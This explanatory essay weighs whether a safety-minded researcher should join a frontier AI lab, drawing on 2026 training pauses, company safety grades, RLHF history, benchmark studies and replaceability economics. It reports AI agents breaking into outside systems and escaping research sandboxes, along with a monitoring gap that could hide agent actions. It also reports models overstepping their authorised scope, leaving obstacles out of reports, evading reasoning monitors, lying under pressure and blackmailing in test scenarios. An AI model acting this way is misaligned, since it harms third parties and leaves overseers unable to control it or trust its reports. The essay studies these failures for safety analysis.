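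Companies other than Anthropic have also retreated from commitments to pause development. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* had listed conditions for halting development as a feature that company policies shared. In July 2026, Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reported the index's finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned such commitments. According to the index, some of them cited conditions that depend on competitors.

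Competition could explain why four rivals moved in the same direction, but they may also have been approaching the same thresholds or responding to the same new laws. OpenAI, for example, has published a separate framework to show how its practices fit California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice. A company that expects officials to compare its conduct with its written policy has a reason to promise less, whatever its competitors do.

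### The pauses of 2026

In the second half of 2026, companies that had just loosened their promises to pause began to pause. In July, during a test, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, linked the company's new measures to this incident and to early evidence that its next model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity.

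OpenAI had by then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the stricter security standards brought significant costs and delays to frontier research. The new monitoring alone adds an estimated 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* reports that Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said people could not continue their work until the training runs met the requirements, however long that took.

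In September a research model exploited a configuration error and got limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems. The agents escaped in several ways, some of them through previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October, eleven days after stopping, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*.

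OpenAI resumed training without internet access for the models. Later that month, METR and Redwood Research reported weaknesses they had found in an earlier pilot review, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched everything affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes when The Straits Times published *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

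OpenAI also scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in late September because the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization", or at telling users what work it had done. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra nearly two months later, days before Anthropic's stock-market debut, and claimed that the new model beat Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a test of professional work at a fraction of the cost.

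The replacement was not clearly safer than the model already on sale. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's safety report, in which GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. But the newer model was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work, and in some tests it was better at evading the monitors that read its reasoning. The omissions resemble one of OpenAI's stated reasons for shelving GPT-6.1. The comparison is with GPT-6, so GPT-6.2 may still be a large improvement on GPT-6.1. OpenAI also says it applied its strongest safeguards yet.

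Anthropic was holding back too, so OpenAI gave up less by its restraint than it would have alone. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic said its own models had breached real-world systems during evaluations. In a 31 August post, Anthropic said it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that Anthropic later told Axios it had delayed a stage of pretraining to strengthen safety, and that it temporarily suspended some tests that gave models access to the internet.

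Neither company had announced a general halt by late November. Staff at both were debating whether to keep future models inside the company or to stop training more advanced ones. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had called for a limit on the most powerful systems until there are reliable ways to control them. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 on 17 November and the next day published *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which says that the company's requirements slow down releases.

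### Why the companies paused

The incidents are the most obvious cause of the pauses, since each of OpenAI's pauses came soon after one. OpenAI denied that the August measures were solely a response to the Hugging Face incident, and described them as part of a wider tightening as its models became more capable. Its own policy probably also mattered, because the *Preparedness Framework* already required safeguards during development for a model at the Critical level. If so, the August measures are evidence that a written commitment can still constrain a company during a race. OpenAI said at the time that it was rewriting the framework, although it still used the framework's levels to classify GPT-6.2 in November.

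Concern about reputation and legal liability could have led to much the same behaviour. By October OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, an embarrassing disclosure to make while raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. An agent that breaks into other people's computers can bring its developer lawsuits, investigations and lost customers, so the developer has selfish reasons to stop it even with a rival close behind. It has weaker selfish reasons to prevent a danger that would mainly harm strangers years later, so the pauses are weak evidence about how companies would handle that kind of risk.

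It is hard to tell how much the staff contributed. Whether a company stops for two days or two months after an incident depends partly on its staff, who have to argue for the pause, decide what counts as fixed, and tell colleagues that they can't run their experiments. Glaese and Pachocki helped to present and defend the August measures, so safety-minded people were clearly involved. But nothing public shows what OpenAI would have done if different people had held their jobs.

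Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says in his second essay on pacing the frontier that the company has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that Anthropic sometimes gives something up to do the right thing, but says that at other times it doesn't, and that sometimes circumstances leave it no choice. Amodei's claim would be easier to assess if the company published how much it had given up.

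### How the companies compare

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI and other technologies, publishes the broadest recent comparison of the companies' safety efforts. For the summer 2026 edition, its staff gathered evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators, such as testing for dangerous abilities and protection for whistleblowers. Seven experts then graded the companies in six areas, against an absolute standard rather than against one another, and chose for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. A company's overall score is the average of its grades in the six areas, on a scale where 4.0 is an A and 2.0 is a C.

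| Company | Overall score | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | 1.32 | C− | F |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | D | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F |

The grades reward openness as well as safety. One indicator is whether a company answered the Institute's survey, and four of the nine didn't. Another is whether it has endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe, so a company also loses credit for disagreeing with that policy. The Institute relied mainly on public information and couldn't verify the companies' claims or assess how well they protect their model weights. Mistral, which came last and lets anyone download and modify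 its models, told AFP that the method doesn't suit its approach to developing models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*.

Small changes in grade between editions mean little. OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C after the December 2025 edition, which Cumming (2025) announced in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*. But the Institute had since added two indicators and a new panellist, Robert Trager, who co-authored several of the race models in the previous section. The evidence also ends before the Hugging Face attack, so the grades don't reflect the pauses.

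The companies near the front of the race have the best scores, and several that are further behind have the worst. This could be because developers who are losing cut corners. It could also be because rich companies can afford to run tests and publish long reports, and journalists and legislators ask famous companies for them. With nine companies and so many differences between them, the ranking isn't enough to separate these explanations.

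None of the 37 indicators measures the share of computing power or staff that a company devotes to safety. That is a pity, because this share comes closest to the quantity in the race models, how much progress a developer will give up to be careful. A share of computing power is also what OpenAI promised its superalignment team.

### What the record can establish about cause

The strongest evidence that competition weakened safety concerns promises about the future. Anthropic cited other developers' behaviour when it dropped its pledge, and OpenAI wrote a similar condition into its policy before it had announced any occasion to use it. One would expect rivalry to affect such promises first, because a company that binds itself alone fears losing ground in every future contest. The evidence that competition changed what companies actually did is much weaker. The superalignment team may have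 been short of chips because of the race, but the reason may also have been that the business wanted more customers or that managers had stopped listening to Sutskever.

The 2026 pauses show that a company in a race can stop, but competition may still make companies stop too late and restart too soon, which matters more to the researcher. Eleven days may have been enough for OpenAI to repair its systems, or the company may have hurried because Anthropic was close behind. Nobody outside can tell without seeing what safety staff asked for and what they got.

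The public record is also lopsided. A test that a company never ran, or an experiment that a manager cancelled early, usually leaves no public trace. Some of the accounts that do exist come from people who resigned, who have a reason to describe neglect, or from people raising money, who have a reason to say they made sacrifices for safety. A better study would follow one company's spending on safety over several years as its lead over competitors grew and shrank, and compare the safety requests it refused with the reasons managers gave at the time. The companies have those records, and a safety-motivated employee might see some of them, though perhaps only after taking the job.

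## How the same job can add to both safety and speed

Suppose the researcher takes the alignment job and spends a year training the company's model to do what users ask without lying or taking steps that nobody authorised. If she succeeds, the model will be less dangerous, but it will also be a better product, so the company will probably sell more of it and have more to spend on the next one. How these two effects compare depends on the kind of work, and even for the best-known example, estimates of how much it speeds up AI development differ severalfold.

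### Five routes to faster AI

Safety work adds speed most directly by making models more useful. A model that reliably follows instructions can do jobs that an equally knowledgeable but erratic model can't. This brings dangerous AI much closer only if unreliability is what holds the technology back. That might be the case if customers don't trust the capable models they have, or if the company wants to use AI agents to help build the next model but can't rely on their reports.

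More useful models bring in more revenue, which attracts investment. That investment speeds up the whole industry if it pays for chips that nobody would otherwise have made, but much less if the company is mostly buying chips that its rivals would have bought. Since the extra revenue comes from the extra usefulness, an estimate that includes both shouldn't count the same speed-up twice.

Safety work can also improve a company's reputation. Remmelt Ellen, who wrote the complaint about the 80,000 Hours job board, suspects that companies use their alignment research to look safety-conscious and avoid stricter rules. The effect would be large if legislators were ready to pass a law that slowed development but dropped it because they trusted the company, whereas if no such law had a chance of passing, the company would gain only some goodwill.

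Ellen adds that the same image attracts other idealistic engineers and researchers. These recruits affect the pace of AI most if they are very skilled, would otherwise have worked on something else, and end up making models more powerful. A well-known safety researcher may bring in several such people just by accepting the job.

Finally, safety research produces ideas that other people can use. An alignment experiment might reveal a cheaper way to train a model, and the researcher's colleagues will hear about it even if she never publishes. She has more control over whether it spreads outside the company, because she can withhold it until somebody else finds it and then work openly on its uses for safety. An idea speeds up AI development most when it is hard to find and easy to copy.

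### The dispute over human feedback

Several of these routes come up in the argument over reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In the standard version, a model writes two answers to the same request and a person picks the better one. Engineers use many such choices to train a second network, the reward model, which predicts people's choices by scoring each answer. If answer A scores d points more than answer B, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 1/(1 + exp(−d)), which is 73% for a lead of one point and 88% for two. The engineers then use reinforcement learning to train the first model to write answers that score highly.

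When a model learns from people's judgments of its answers, nobody has to write down what makes an answer good. This helps a lot when the aim is as vague as "be helpful", but the model might win approval by deceiving the people who judge it.

Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020, and defended that decision in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He had expected the simple version of RLHF to run into trouble when people could no longer judge the consequences of a model's actions. He wanted it working anyway, so that researchers could study real failures and build remedies on top of it, such as debate, in which AI systems argue with each other to help a human judge. Before 2017, most of the researchers he talked to thought that training on expensive human judgments was impractical, so they had little interest in how it might later go wrong.

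He thinks his work on RLHF did little to speed up AI. In his view, training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and other people would have developed RLHF by the time it mattered much to profits. His "wild guess" is that all his work at OpenAI in those years, including early language model training, sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent and brought powerful AI a few days closer. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is about four days.

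*Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* appeared shortly after ChatGPT came out, and it baffled a critic in the comments. The critic thought RLHF was almost the only real difference between ChatGPT and the earlier GPT-3. ChatGPT had set off an arms race between Google and Microsoft, which the critic estimated had brought about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. Others also didn't seem to be about to develop RLHF anyway. A year and a half after GPT-3, the only other company pursuing capabilities with its own RLHF system was Anthropic, and many of its staff had come from OpenAI.

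Christiano answered that ChatGPT succeeded because it was a conversational assistant, was easy to try, and showed the public how far language models had come. He thought people would have found that out soon, probably when GPT-4 appeared. He accepted that ChatGPT might have raised AI investment by 2% to 5%, and guessed that without its release powerful AI would arrive one to four weeks later. The critic estimated eight to sixteen weeks, partly because the critic thought the new money was aimed more directly at general AI than most AI investment was.

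These estimates are for ChatGPT as a whole. The critic gave RLHF at least half the credit, which comes to at least four to eight weeks, and Christiano gave it much less. He had seen only modest differences between two OpenAI models, one trained to imitate highly rated answers and the next trained with RLHF. The comparison is rough, because OpenAI may have changed other things at the same time, including the pretraining data. The critic pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which was reportedly trained without RLHF and behaved so badly that the critic called it economically unviable. Another commenter replied that Microsoft had trained it poorly, since it repeated itself in ways that other models without RLHF did not.

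Another commenter argued that Christiano's work made no difference if others would have developed RLHF anyway, and did harm by speeding up AI if they wouldn't have. Christiano replied that doing something sooner matters even if it would have happened eventually, and that a harmful effect still has to be weighed against the good ones. His reply is right, but it applies to the harm as well as the good. If RLHF would have come a year later without him, then he brought forward both its commercial use and research into its failures by a year.

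The research that was supposed to follow RLHF also arrived later than Christiano had hoped. He concedes that he expected debate and similar methods to start working on models about a hundred times smaller than they turned out to need. He thinks the most compelling argument against the value of his work is that he could have waited for someone else to develop RLHF and spent the time on something that worked at a smaller scale. The episode suggests that RLHF sped up AI by somewhere between days and a couple of months, and that its early arrival helped alignment less than its inventors had planned. 80,000 Hours also thinks that RLHF arguably sped up the field, but guesses that a lot of alignment research still reduces risk on balance.

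### Interpretability, testing, security, policy and pretraining

Interpretability might let a company check whether a model is pursuing a hidden aim, which reading its answers cannot establish. It could also show engineers which parts of a network are wasted and how to train a more efficient one. The efficiency gains would be large only if researchers understood networks well enough to redesign them and this knowledge worked better than trial and error. Catching a deceptive model would probably require the same depth of understanding, so the safety benefit and the risk of faster development are likely to arrive together.

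Staff who test for dangerous capabilities tell the company when it needs stronger safeguards. For example, early evidence from Astra was one of the reasons for OpenAI's measures in August 2026. But a good test of a skill can also help engineers improve that skill, since they can train successive versions of a model and keep whichever scores highest. This is a serious worry for hacking or autonomous research, which customers pay for in milder forms, and a smaller one for knowledge of biological weapons. Testers can reduce the risk by keeping the test questions away from the people who train the model.

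Security staff add the most safety relative to speed. They protect the company's investment, which may make investors more willing to fund the next model, but they also slow research, as OpenAI found when it tightened its rules. 80,000 Hours thinks some jobs that reduce risk might even slow progress on balance. Security staff also help prevent theft, which would give a powerful model to someone who had paid for neither its training nor its safeguards, and might make the company feel it had to hurry.

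The effect of writing company policy depends mostly on what the policy replaces. A rule that makes the company stop and test can prevent a disaster that no law covers. But the same rule speeds up the industry if legislators accept it in place of a law that would have bound every developer. The policy writer can't control how politicians use her work, but she can refuse to overstate how strong a rule is.

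Pretraining work adds to speed directly. Someone who makes large training runs cheaper or more reliable is working on the main driver of the technology. Across the base models in one 2024 study, described below, the correlation between computing power and capability was 0.97, where 1 would mean that more computing power always went with more capability. The safety benefits are indirect, such as a better understanding of how models develop or a say in later decisions. Christiano himself thinks the bigger argument against what safety-minded people did at OpenAI is that they helped train language models, not that they worked on RLHF.

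### Whether safety scores measure safety

A company that wants to show progress on safety usually reports scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. If a model scores better just because it is bigger, the company can call ordinary capabilities work a gain in safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examines how often this is possible.

The researchers first gave each model a single capability score, a weighted combination of its results on twelve tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They set the weights using principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the combination that best captures the differences between models. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation among the 26 chat models they studied. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and measured the correlation between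 the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means that the more capable model always has the better safety score, and −1 means that it always has the worse one.

| Benchmark | What a good score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long texts (used in research on supervising advanced AI) | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Doesn't repeat popular misconceptions | 0.81 |
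| MT-Bench | Gives answers of the kind people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats social groups alike in decisions | 0.33 |
| Human Jailbreaks | Refuses harmful requests despite trick prompts | −0.31 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaves ethically in text adventure games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

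The capability tests correlated with one another at about 0.68 on average. By that standard, the first four benchmarks in the table are hard to tell apart from capability tests. The study found the same problem in around half of the safety benchmarks it examined.

A small change in scoring can make a test of overconfidence also reward a model for knowing more. A model that is 90% sure of each answer and right 90% of the time is not overconfident, and neither is one that is 60% sure and right 60% of the time. But the Brier score, a common measure that averages the squared gap between a model's confidence and the outcome, gives the first model 0.09 and the second 0.24, where lower is better. The first model scores better because it knows more. When Ren and colleagues switched from the Brier score to a measure of overconfidence alone, the correlation between language models' scores and their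 accuracy dropped from 0.96 to 0.20.

These results show that capabilities work can pass for safety work, but not that a safety researcher who improves one of these scores makes models more capable. The study compared finished models, not the effects of particular techniques. A high correlation still matters when a researcher chooses a problem. If the next, larger model will fix a problem anyway, a year of her time does more good on one that larger models make worse, such as sycophancy.

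The paper's evidence doesn't fully support its conclusion that alignment theory is a counterproductive guide to safety research. Theorists mostly worry about how a very capable system would behave when it could get away with disobedience. MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversational questions, can't test that. The correlations are better evidence that the benchmarks are flawed than that the worry is misplaced. The study also left out interpretability, because that field had no well-established benchmarks.

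Some of the same researchers then built *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), which tests honesty separately from knowledge. They asked each model a factual question neutrally to find out what it believed, then pressured it to say something false, for example by asking it to write misleading publicity. They counted a lie when the model contradicted its own belief. Grok 2 lied in 63% of cases and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 27%. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). Part of the negative correlation may come from the scoring, since the test can't count a lie when a model has no consistent belief about a fact, and weaker models probably have fewer consistent beliefs.

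Later studies of AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of just answering questions, give a more mixed picture. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran up to 22 models through four agent-safety benchmarks. Models with more knowledge were better at completing ordinary tasks (a correlation of 0.60) but seemed more likely to blackmail people or leak secrets in fictional scenarios. The correlation between knowledge and good behaviour in those scenarios was −0.44, but it weakened to −0.16 when the researchers expanded the comparison to 40 models, so there may be no stable relationship. On one benchmark, a program that labelled every record of an agent's behaviour "unsafe" would score 0.69 on the headline measure, higher than five of the 21 real models with valid results. The researchers call their analyses exploratory.

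By contrast, *LPS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that operate a computer through long tasks, found that more capable models generally behaved more safely, though capability alone wasn't enough to make them safe. Whether a more capable model is safer probably depends on the danger. It makes fewer careless mistakes, but it can also do more damage on purpose or for a malicious user. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) gives the example of GPT-5, which one might judge less safe than GPT-2 because GPT-2 can't help design a weapon.

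Some evidence suggests that people can do safety work without adding much speed. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of how agents fail, reports that training aimed specifically at safe behaviour made agents much less vulnerable than general gains in capability would predict. If this is right, safety can be improved separately from general capability, and a researcher can ask a prospective manager which of the team's results would have appeared anyway in the next, larger model.

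### What access to the inside makes possible

An outsider can usually query a finished model through the same connection that customers use. An employee can study a model before release, change its training and observe the effects, then check whether the fix still works once millions of people use the model. The job also gives her extra computing power and colleagues. 80,000 Hours adds that someone writing safety policies works better with access to the staff and systems that have to follow them.

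The first RLHF experiments on OpenAI's language models are an example. In 2017 Christiano and a colleague tried the method on an older type of language model, but the results weren't promising enough to justify expanding the work. The following year Geoffrey Irving started a larger team at OpenAI. It completed its first RLHF project on language models in 2019, and had to build much of its own infrastructure because GPT-2 was being developed at the same time. OpenAI didn't announce GPT-2 until February 2019, so nobody outside the company could have run the same experiments while the team was preparing them. An academic could have tried the idea on a weaker model, but Christiano's first attempt suggests that the results would have been discouraging.

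The example also shows a drawback of the access that comes with working at an AI company. After a follow-up project made the method look ready for production, some team members began applying it to OpenAI's products, and that work led to a separate team. The same discovery might have taken longer to reach customers if it had been made at a university.

Outsiders can still do a lot. *Safetywashing* came from a nonprofit and several universities, and *Safety, or Just Capability?* came from independent researchers who reached the models over the internet. But they ran into limits. *Safetywashing* could include only 21 of its 26 chat models in the comparison with computing power, because companies don't publish all the necessary figures. Wang and colleagues couldn't fully determine which version of a model a company was serving. Outsiders can retrain models whose weights are public, but the leading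 companies rarely publish the weights of their newest models.

The gap is narrower when companies give outside evaluators access. METR and Redwood Research found weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring from outside the company, and Anthropic has also given outside evaluators access. If the researcher's second offer came with such access, she would give up less by turning the company down. But she would still need the company's permission, and it would be easier for her to test a safeguard than to redesign the training that made it necessary.

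### Does in-house research enable scaling, or excuse it?

When software engineers ask Joe Rogero whether they should work at a frontier AI company, he always says no. He argued in 2025 that most of the safety work these companies do either enables them to keep scaling or gives them an excuse to, while the hard problems of alignment stay unsolved. This concerns him more than the possibility that managers will move a safety researcher to capabilities work.

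Some safety work enables the next release. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because it wasn't good enough at staying within its authorised scope, so anyone who improved that behaviour in GPT-6.2 helped OpenAI to release a new model. That is a benefit if the problem they fixed was the main danger. If they fixed only the visible symptom, the company may have released a model it would otherwise have kept back for good reason. The researcher's own work would then have added the extra speed that, in the race models, offsets safety gains.

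Rogero also expects the companies to favor research that helps them scale. OpenAI's record fits this quite well, since it put RLHF into its products and left the superalignment team short of chips. But Anthropic has recently moved many capabilities researchers to safety, according to Zarkesh. A company that wanted safety research only for its commercial value would have less reason to move them, though it might if unreliable agents had become its biggest commercial problem.

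The charge that safety research provides an excuse is closer to Ellen's concern. He objects to roles he calls close to ceremonial, in which a well-meaning safety researcher can't hope to keep up with the scaling. He would rather companies left such posts empty and were open about their recklessness. In other industries, he points out, engineers make a machine safe by first deciding what it is for, who will use it and where. He would welcome staff who narrowed the uses of AI in this way, but he thinks the companies' leaders want systems that anyone can use for anything.

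One person replied by asking him whether he would really prefer that nobody at these companies worked on safety. This person doubted that the research is ceremonial, and argued that capabilities researchers would take the danger more seriously if they ate lunch every day with someone who worried about it. Ellen answered that such conversations mean little if the worried staff never resist anything.

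The excuse does harm only if it persuades somebody, and it is hard to say whom it persuades. OpenAI dissolved its best-known safety team in 2024, and two years later it was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, so investors don't seem to have needed the reassurance, though legislators and idealistic recruits may have. Ellen's argument is strongest for a researcher whose name appears in the company's publicity but whose requests for computing power go unanswered.

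One reader made a more basic reply to Rogero, accusing him of selective fatalism. If a frontier AI company has even a 20% chance of aligning superintelligence, the reader wrote, one person who raised that to 20.01% would have achieved something incredible. A defender of Rogero's view replied by supposing that nonprofit researchers, given enough time, have an 80% chance of solving the problem. Joining the company would then do net harm if it sped up AI enough to lower that chance by as little as 0.0025 percentage points.

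That figure follows if the two efforts are independent and success by either is enough. Raising the company's chance by 0.01 points helps only in the 20% of cases where the nonprofits fail, so it raises the overall chance of success by 0.002 points. Lowering the nonprofits' chance by 0.0025 points hurts only in the 80% of cases where the company fails, so it lowers the overall chance by the same 0.002 points. The result depends on who is more likely to succeed. If the company had the 80% chance and the nonprofits the 20%, she could lower the nonprofits' chance by up to 0.04 points before her work did net harm.

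The calculation also assumes that a company would use the nonprofits' solution. Another reader doubted this, and argued that outside research is wasted unless people inside understand it well enough to apply it. Someone defending Rogero's position thought capabilities staff could probably follow a flawless alignment manual written by outsiders. But researchers are more likely to produce partial methods that need adapting to each new model, and a company without alignment staff would struggle with those. This is a good reason for some safety researchers to work inside, but it doesn't show that a company that already has many needs one more.

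### When acceleration costs less time than it seems

Acceleration may lose less time than these arguments assume because of a hardware overhang, in which progress that people hold back now can happen faster later. Suppose the computing power available for the largest training run doubles every year, and companies would normally train models with 1, 2, 4 and then 8 units. If they stopped after the first model but chip factories kept working, they could go straight to 8 units three years later. The new model would be somewhat weaker than it might have been, because training methods would not have improved. But it would arrive in the same year, and nobody would have been able to study the two models in between.

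Christiano makes a similar argument about money. If companies spend less on AI now, they can increase their spending faster later, so he would much rather the first training run that transforms society cost $10 billion than $1 billion. Presumably this is because a company that had spent only $1 billion could quickly afford a run ten times as large. He thinks effects like these cancel most of the benefit of slowing progress by avoiding RLHF.

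Even if he is right that the overhang would cancel most of a delay, some of the delay would remain. Suppose the researcher's work brings powerful AI four days closer and the overhang would have cancelled 75% of any delay. The world has still lost the equivalent of one day. The overhang makes her acceleration good only if a delay would leave the world worse off than no delay.

The argument also assumes that the supply of chips would keep growing if AI research slowed down. But companies buy chips because they expect AI to earn money, so if progress slowed for long, they would order fewer and manufacturers would build fewer factories. 80,000 Hours points out that OpenAI has defended rapid deployment by saying it lets society adapt gradually, while its chief executive pursued large ventures to increase computing power. More chips would make any future overhang bigger, so these ventures cast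 doubt on his sincerity, as 80,000 Hours says, but they don't refute the argument.

A commenter on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* objected more simply that people could also decide not to rush forward after a delay. If a law limited the size of training runs, spare chips would not have to cause a sudden jump in capabilities. An overhang is therefore a bigger problem for a temporary pause with nothing to follow it than for lasting capability restraint.

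The harm also depends on when the time is lost. Christiano believes most effective safety work will happen when researchers have systems close to the dangerous ones, because they can't see problems such as deliberate deception until then. Few people were doing anything to reduce the risk in 2018, so he thinks losing a week then did no major harm. He thinks an earlier public awakening like the one ChatGPT caused might even have been good. His critic thought ChatGPT had made things worse by bringing Microsoft and Google into the race, because they would make regulation harder. Another commenter thought large companies might welcome rules that hurt smaller competitors, and that a frightened public might demand them.

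This reasoning leaves out some of the value of early weeks. Legislators need years to write and test a law, however many researchers are at work, and some research becomes useful only after others have built on it, which was Christiano's reason for starting RLHF early. The commenter who objected to the overhang argument also doubted that advanced AI will make alignment research easier, because reckless people can use it too and it may be less trustworthy.

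For someone choosing a job in late 2026, though, the argument about early and late weeks now counts against speeding up AI. 80,000 Hours' review of company jobs quotes an adviser who thought that speeding up AI did little harm to safety at the time, compared with the benefit of being in a better position nearer the critical period. The adviser based this on conference attendance in 2021. Since then, models have started to break into other companies' systems, and thousands of people can study the behaviour that Christiano was waiting for. If safety research is most productive close to the danger, a week of acceleration now sets safety back much more than one did in 2018.

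## What changes if one person turns the job down

If the researcher turns down the alignment job, the company will probably offer it to someone else. 80,000 Hours has heard people argue that taking a slightly harmful job at an AI company does no real damage, because so many others have applied for it. They assume that the company would hire someone else who would do the same work about as well, and that the researcher is responsible only for the difference her choice makes. If all of that is true, she adds little harm by taking the job.

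The last assumption is a moral one that many people reject. She can at least partly check the other two, which are claims about hiring.

### The same reasoning shrinks the good

The best-known version of the argument is in MacAskill's *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2013). MacAskill, a philosopher who helped to found 80,000 Hours, imagines a graduate named Sophie who saves ten lives a week working for a charity. If she hadn't taken the post, a slightly less efficient worker would have taken it and saved nine, so the difference she makes is one life a week. He reasons about harm in the same way. If Sophie refuses an engineering job at a petrochemical company, another engineer takes it and the company emits as much carbon dioxide as before. If she accepts, she makes nobody worse off, as long as she causes no more emissions than the other engineer would have.

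But Sophie takes the petrochemical job to do good by donating much of what she earns, and the other engineer probably wouldn't have made those donations. A safety-motivated employee usually expects to do good through the work itself, which someone else might also have done. If she discounts the harm of her job because a substitute would have caused it anyway, she has to discount the good the substitute would have done too. MacAskill accepts this for charity workers, and guesses that half of the good a typical graduate would do in a charity job would happen anyway.

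Suppose the researcher would produce 10 units of safety and 6 units of harm from faster AI if she took the alignment job. The units are invented, but the example illustrates how much the effect of turning the job down depends on who would replace her.

| If she declines, the company hires | Safety from that person | Harm from that person | What she adds by accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone 10% less productive at everything | 9 | 5.4 | 1 safety, 0.6 harm |
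| Someone who works as fast but cares little about safety | 3 | 6 | 7 safety, no harm |
| Someone as careful but weaker at engineering | 10 | 4 | No safety, 2 harm |
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 10 safety, 6 harm |

If her substitute would be a little worse at everything, the good and the harm of her taking the job shrink in the same proportion. Her choice then matters less, but replaceability doesn't change whether it does more good than harm. That can change only if the gap between her and the substitute is larger in how much they improve safety than in how much they speed up the race, or the reverse. If she is a stronger engineer but no more careful, for example, she does harm by taking the job, even if the job itself does more good than harm.

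One of MacAskill's examples is Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis and used the money to save 1,200 Jews. MacAskill argues that we should admire him partly because he deliberately ran the factories less efficiently than another manager would have. A safety-motivated employee on a pretraining team would find that hard to copy. One adviser in 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous advice*, the survey behind its 2023 review, tells such employees to spend at least 95% of their working time doing the job well, because colleagues listen to criticism from high performers. An employee who follows that advice will probably speed up the work more than her substitute would.

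### Whether the company would hire someone else

80,000 Hours used to rely on this argument more than it does now. In *'Replaceability' isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)* (2015), Benjamin Todd, its other founder, apologised for presenting it too simply, sometimes as a partial defence of potentially harmful jobs. He also worried that it had put people off jobs where they could have done a lot of good. The argument shows only that a person's real effect is smaller than it looks, and even half the effect of a very harmful job would still be a great harm.

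Economists would start with a supply and demand model, in which an extra person willing to do a job lowers pay very slightly. Companies respond by creating a few more jobs, and some other workers leave for another industry. 80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* uses this model to estimate how many jobs one more applicant creates.

Suppose that for each $1,000 fall in salaries, AI companies create two more engineering jobs and two engineers leave the industry. When one more engineer arrives, pay has to fall by $250 before there is room for everyone. At that point the companies have created half a job, and half an engineer has left. These halves are averages over many such decisions. If the companies were more eager and created six jobs for each $1,000, pay would fall by only $125, and they would create three-quarters of a job. In general,

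extra jobs = d/(d + s)

where d is the number of jobs companies create when pay falls by a given amount, and s is the number of workers who leave. The result is always between 0 and 1. Todd thinks it is usually between 0.2 and 0.8.

No company would notice a $250 change in the market, but companies would notice if 1,000 engineers stayed away, and each engineer would be responsible, on average, for a thousandth of the effect.

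Some employers don't have a fixed number of jobs. Kuhn's *Replaceability arguments are overblown* gives the example of Jane Street, a trading firm that hires everyone it finds who is good enough. Someone who joins a firm like that displaces nobody. One commenter replied that the firm must have set its standard somehow, and would probably raise it as more good people entered the field. That would bring the long-run effect closer to the supply-and-demand estimate.

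Frontier AI companies seem to be more like Jane Street than like a firm with a fixed number of positions. 80,000 Hours thinks their high salaries and fast hiring suggest that they are short of talent. It also thinks that risk-reducing jobs can be very hard to fill, because they require unusual skill and often years of experience.

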